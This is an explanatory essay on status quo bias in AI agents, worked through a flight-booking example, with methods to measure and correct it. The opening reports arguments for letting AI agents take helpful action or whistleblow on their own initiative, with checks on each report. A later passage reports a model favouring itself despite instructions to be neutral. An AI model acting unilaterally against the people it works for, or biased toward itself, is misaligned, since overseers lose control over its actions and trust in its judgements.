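Sometimes declining isn't enough. Davidson and MacAskill (2026), in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, use examples such as a lorry driver who stops to help after a crash to argue that AI systems should sometimes take helpful action too. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues for letting AI agents report wrongdoing, with checks on each report and protection against false ones. With those checks, a report is closer to raising a concern than to acting alone, because somebody else decides what happens next.

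Stopping partway can also do more harm than finishing or never starting. If the agent cancels flight A and only then has doubts about booking flight B, stopping leaves the client with no flight. The agent should raise its concerns before it cancels anything.

A preference for expected behaviour also gives little guidance when it isn't clear whose expectations should count. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* objects that the constitution is "extremely unclear" about some edge cases, such as what Claude may do if the people directing it have no legitimate authority.

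### When inertia is justified

The case for keeping the current course is strongest when someone has measured how well it works. Knowing what the current course is isn't enough. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) shows that a learner can estimate an unknown baseline from records of its behavior and lose little performance. But the method only guarantees doing about as well as the baseline, which is little help if the baseline is bad.

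The drawbacks of changing must also be real, and the agent should count each one only once. In the original flight example, B's score already accounts for the switching fee. If the agent also requires a ten-point gain before it switches, that margin must account for some other drawback. The margin may be reasonable if the client's spouse has arranged to meet flight A. If the designer meant it to cover the fee, the agent is counting the fee twice.

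If a change takes few resources and is easy to undo, an agent can try it without knowing much about how good the current course is. If staying on the current course would be harder to undo than changing, the agent should need a better reason to stay than to change.

Finally, somebody should choose the threshold openly and explain it. Other people can question the N in Laroche and colleagues' rule, or compare a stated threshold with the harm from misses and false alarms. They can't easily do that with "only if necessary", or with a threshold that exists only in a model's weights. An open threshold can still be wrong, but a client who knows that the agent requires a ten-point gain can ask to lower the requirement to five.

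## How can the bias be measured and reduced?

A bias towards the current course is harder to challenge than a stated threshold because it rarely shows in a single decision. An agent that keeps flight A may be biased, or A may be the better flight. Philosophers and economists have developed ways to tell these explanations apart in people, and designers can adapt those methods to agents.

### The reversal test

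In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) consider people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Most of them would also deny that lowering it would be better, so they must think that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Most quantities have few local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one. People who reject both directions should therefore be able to explain why the present level is a local optimum. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

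Suppose an agent plans for a car to drop the client at the airport two hours before departure. The designer asks the agent whether two and a half hours would be better, and then asks the same about one and a half hours. If the agent rejects both, it should be able to explain why two hours is right.

The agent may have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that the burden of making a change can outweigh its benefit, and that a change can risk a large loss for a small gain. They also accept that evolution may have tuned some traits, such as the size of the heart, but this argument fails if the environment has changed since. Similarly, the agent may have chosen two hours to suit the morning queues, but that reason no longer holds once flight A leaves in the afternoon.

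Flights A and B aren't points on a scale, so the designer has to swap which one the client holds instead, and check whether the agent would move the client from B to A. If the agent would keep whichever flight the client has, either the switching fee is larger than the difference in value between the flights or the agent is biased.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test accounts for the drawbacks of change. They imagine a poison in the water supply that slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets this. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they originally were. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison, since people who let their intelligence rise have already weighed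 the risks and disruption.

Suppose roadworks add half an hour to the airport car's drive, and the agent moves the pickup earlier to keep the two-hour margin. When the roadworks end, the client will arrive two and a half hours early unless the agent moves the pickup back, which is free. An agent that leaves the pickup time alone has accepted the margin it rejected before. At least one of its choices depends on what was already in place, but the test doesn't show which. The longer margin may be better, or the agent may just prefer to do nothing.

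The main objection to these tests is that a reasonable person can fail them. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, points out that failing the reversal test is evidence of bias but not proof, and argues that it can be rational to favour a valuable thing because it already exists. This second argument is more relevant when an agent is planning the renovation of an old house than when it is booking flights. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think.

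Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so a designer should check the agent's reason for the two hours against real queue times before accepting it.

### Letting a coin decide

The reversal tests look for inconsistent judgements. Levitt (2020) tested whether people who keep things as they are would have been better off changing. For *Heads or Tails*, he set up a website for people who were struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or dye their hair. They tossed a simulated coin to get an instruction either to make the change or to keep things as they were for at least two months. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed people two and six months later. He also surveyed friends or relatives whom some of them had named.

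People didn't have to obey the coin. For decisions that independent raters considered important, getting "change" made people about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed six months later. On a ten-point scale, it also made them about 0.24 points happier on average. If the coin affected happiness only by affecting the decision, that whole difference came from the 11% whose decision it altered, so each of them gained about

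0.24 / 0.112 = 2.15 points.

The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. After two months, the effect on happiness was too small to distinguish from chance, and less important decisions had no clear effect at either time.

People who are truly torn between changing and staying should do about equally well either way. If those who change do better, they had been requiring too strong a case for change, as a gate does when its threshold is too high. Ordinary records can't show this because people who change differ from people who stay, but the coin toss made the two groups comparable.

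The study has weaknesses. Most participants were fans of Levitt's work who were willing to use a coin toss to help make a life decision. The six-month result for important decisions rests on 2,874 replies from about 8,000 tosses, partly because the study ended before some people's second survey was due. People who followed the coin were also more likely to reply, which Levitt estimates could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on behaviour. It would have been a more serious problem if happy people who got "change" were especially likely to reply, but he found no sign of this.

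The coin may also have affected happiness directly, since someone told to leave a bad job might feel encouraged even if they stay. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points on a ten-point scale, which is hard to believe and very imprecise. Levitt's 2016 version of *Heads or Tails* calls the results "merely suggestive", which seems right.

### An audit of 100 decisions

A designer can ask an agent about the same case many times in different ways, without the agent remembering its previous answers. In a hypothetical audit of 100 decisions, each decision has a current plan and one alternative.

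| How the designer asks | Changes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| "Should the agent change its plan?" | 30 |
| "Should the agent keep its plan?" | 50 |
| Average of the two questions | 40 |
| Choice between two plans with neutral labels, neither marked as current | 55 |

The wording of the question moves the result by up to 10 points in either direction from the average of 40. Removing both the yes/no question and the label marking the current plan adds another 15 changes, so 15 points are associated with being marked as current.

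Each plan needs to appear equally often under each label and in each position. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked 59 model versions to choose between options when none was better. The choices were uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests, including 199 of the 363 tests with meaningless labels. One Cohere model picked the label "RV" in 47 of 48 answers regardless of its position, and Grok 3 picked the first option all 50 times.

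The designer should also repeat some questions without changing anything. In one of Satla and Nagaraj's tests, GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after they changed the labels, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Simply repeating the original questions changed four answers, so the labels probably caused only some of the 11 changes.

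The 15-point gap has several possible causes. One is the change in format, from answering yes or no to choosing between two plans. To check this, the designer can keep the neutral labels and mark one plan as current. If the agent then makes 46 changes, the mark accounts for 9 of the 15 points and the change in format accounts for the other 6.

Even those 9 points may include a preference for inaction, unless the audit adds cases where the plan will change if the agent does nothing. The agent can also reasonably infer from the mark that somebody chose the plan for a reason or has already done half the work, so every version should state the known drawbacks of switching.

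Hiding which option is current can also hide something people value. Nebel describes how Coca-Cola replaced its drink in 1985 with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers didn't dislike the new taste, but they objected to losing the old drink. A neutral-label audit would have led to the same mistake because it would have hidden which drink was the current one.

The designer needs to know the right answers before counting any of these gaps as error. Suppose experts decide that 50 of the 100 plans should change. The table compares two ways of asking.

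| How the designer asks | Correct changes | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should the agent change its plan?" | 27 | 23 | 3 |
| Neutral labels | 44 | 6 | 11 |

Neutral labels produce 17 errors, compared with 26 for the first question. But if a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the neutral labels have a total loss of 39 and the first question has a loss of 32. The neutral labels are less biased, but they are better only if a false alarm is less than about twice as bad as a miss.

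The designer should report accuracy separately for plans that should change and plans that should stay. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) scores models by the lower of their accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions, because their average can look good when one is near perfect and the other is terrible.

### Asking for scores

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be neutral, but this may not work. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT or that it was Gemini, and instructed it to be neutral. It still favoured whichever model they said it was.

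If the bias comes from the word "no" or a hidden threshold, the designer can avoid the yes/no question by having the agent score each plan out of 100. Ordinary code then subtracts the scores and compares the difference with a stated threshold. In Lu and colleagues' main task, a graded scale produced no consistent bias. When numbers don't suit the decision, Huang's free-text method also avoids the yes/no question.

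Leaving the comparison to code removes another source of error, since code would always pick the highest score. When Satla and Nagaraj gave models a list of scores and asked for the option with the highest, the 24 versions with enough usable answers were right 93% of the time on average.

This method requires a score for every plan, and somebody has to check past scores against what happened. It can also make a rough guess look precise, and the scores themselves may be biased. In Satla and Nagaraj's tests, models rated the same text about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own than when told it was another model's. That equals less than two points out of 100, so it would matter only when plans have nearly equal scores. The effect may be larger when the agent can see its earlier choice in its own turn, which is a reason to score the plans in a separate context.

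### Correcting for a known lean

If the designer has to keep a yes/no question, they can measure the model's lean and correct for it. Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced a simple way to do this in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each answer. They then divided the model's probabilities on real questions by these figures.

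Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 70% when the input is empty and 60% when the question is about flight A, and "yes" gets the rest. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "no" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "yes". Rescaling these results to add up to 100% gives "yes" a probability of 61%, so the agent changes the booking.

This correction raised a 175-billion-parameter language model's accuracy at sorting news articles from 44% to 74% when the prompt contained no examples, but by only about 5 points when it contained eight. That model is very old, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* finds that some current models still lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

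An empty input isn't always neutral. In an example from *Batch Calibration* (2023), a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model may treat them as a match and lean towards "yes". Likewise, a gate that compares "N/A" with "N/A" might reasonably answer "no change" because the two plans are identical. The designer would then correct for a bias that doesn't exist.

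A newer method uses a second real question instead. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that answer in the role of a particular person. The researchers ask each question again with a neutral role and use the result to estimate the model's default answer. They then remove some of that default, with the amount set by α, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The answers matched those of real people at an α of about 0.5, so removing the whole default would have overcorrected. The models could also spot their own bias when asked to reflect, but reflecting only partly corrected the bias.

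The choice of α can change the outcome. In the flight example, suppose the correction divides each probability by the default raised to the power α. The probability of "yes" is 40% when α is 0, just over 50% when it is 0.5 and 61% when it is 1. To choose a value for α, the designer needs cases with known answers.

The newer method adds a second call to the model for each decision, but doesn't need access to its weights. Designers should measure the bias again whenever they change the model or the wording. They also risk removing a correct tendency. If only one plan in ten needs changing, the model should usually answer "no", and forcing its answers towards an even split would cause many false alarms.

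### Finding alternatives first

Calibration can't help an agent that hasn't identified any alternatives to its current choice. The remedy is to search for alternatives before asking whether to switch. Wang and colleagues' experiment with disabled functions supports this indirectly, because Qwen 2.5 recovered easily when it had a short list of alternatives.

The agent has to search even when it ends up keeping its plan, so this method suits a flight booking better than a decision that a robot makes every second. Searching also introduces a new error, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate. Before switching, the agent should score the top option again using fresh evidence, such as the airline's own timetable instead of the search site's.

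A bad suggestion can also make an agent do worse than it would without help. Satla and Nagaraj had models navigate 96 maps with and without route advice. Even when the models could see the whole map and every reward, misleading advice lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points for Command A and 14 for GPT-4.1 mini. Listing the alternatives without recommending one is therefore safer.

### Running totals and scheduled reviews

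A cumulative sum can catch losses that build up slowly, as it did in Dubey's tests, but only if the designer has a stable baseline. It also misses new opportunities, such as flight B halving in price. Scheduled reviews can catch those, but only if they require the agent to make a fresh choice instead of letting it keep its plan by ignoring the question.

In a fresh choice, the agent gets a plain list of flights and must name one. Failing to answer doesn't count as choosing A. Instead, the case goes to a person, and the client keeps the existing flight until that person decides.

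There is little direct evidence on fresh choices by AI agents. Paglieri and colleagues' tests of planning schedules come closest, but their agent wrote new plans rather than choosing from a list with no option marked as the status quo.

An agent that chooses afresh at each review can also switch back and forth. Suppose flights A and B are equally good and the scores are noisy. In ten reviews, the agent will change flights about five times, and if each change loses 3 points, the client ends up about 15 points worse off without getting a better flight. The agent should therefore first compare the flights without knowing which is current, and code should then subtract the switching loss from the other flight's score. This again favours the current flight in close calls, but by a known amount.

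### Opening the gate at random

After any of these remedies, the agent may still stay too often. A designer can check this with Levitt's method. In a small share of cases where the gate returns "stay", the agent switches anyway, and the designer compares the results with those of similar cases where it stayed.

Suppose the designer picks 200 such cases at random from 10,000 that are safe to change. Switching gains 3 points on average compared with staying, and individual results have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is about 20/√200 = 1.4 points, so a gain of 3 is probably real. With only 50 cases, the standard error would be 2.8, and the same result could easily be chance. If switching had instead lost 3 points on average, the 200 clients would have lost a total of 600 points.

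Agents are easier to test with coin tosses than people are. In Levitt's study, the toss changed only about 11% of important decisions, while a script can make an agent follow every toss. So, other things being equal, the designer needs only about one eightieth as many cases for the same precision.

The most useful cases to test are those just below the threshold. If the agent requires a gain of ten points, the designer can randomly allow some changes with an estimated gain between five and ten. If those changes gain seven points on average, the threshold makes sense only if switching has another drawback worth about seven points.

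With this remedy, the agent deliberately makes some decisions that it expects to be worse. The designer should tell clients about it and restrict it to changes that are easy to undo and don't affect anything other people are relying on, such as changes to refundable tickets. The results may not apply to the cases left out. A company can't answer dangerous biology questions at random or send police to a random sample of users, but it can have trained staff read a random sample of the messages its system didn't flag, to find missed cases without raising an alarm about anyone.

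### Is less bias always better?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should remove these biases. They argue that a mental shortcut can be an error in one setting and useful in another, and that correcting it doesn't make a decision neutral. Their example is a self-driving car heading towards three pedestrians that could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction carries straight on, but anyone who corrects the bias has to make a moral choice about what the car should do.

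Their article presents an argument rather than an experiment, and the argument is weakest for the yes-no bias. It is hard to see how it could help anyone if an agent keeps flight A when asked "Should I change the booking?" but drops it when asked "Should I keep the booking?"

The argument is much stronger for a preference for the current plan, which may make up for drawbacks of switching that the agent's scores leave out, such as disrupting the plans of a spouse who has arranged to meet the flight. Removing that preference could make the agent's decisions worse even though its bias score improves. Biases can also partly offset each other, as Kumaran and colleagues found with overconfidence and overreaction to criticism.

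A designer who finds that a biased agent does better should therefore learn why before correcting the bias. If the bias is protecting the spouse's arrangements, the designer can include those arrangements in the score and then remove the bias. The agent will still keep flight A when somebody is meeting that flight, but can otherwise switch.
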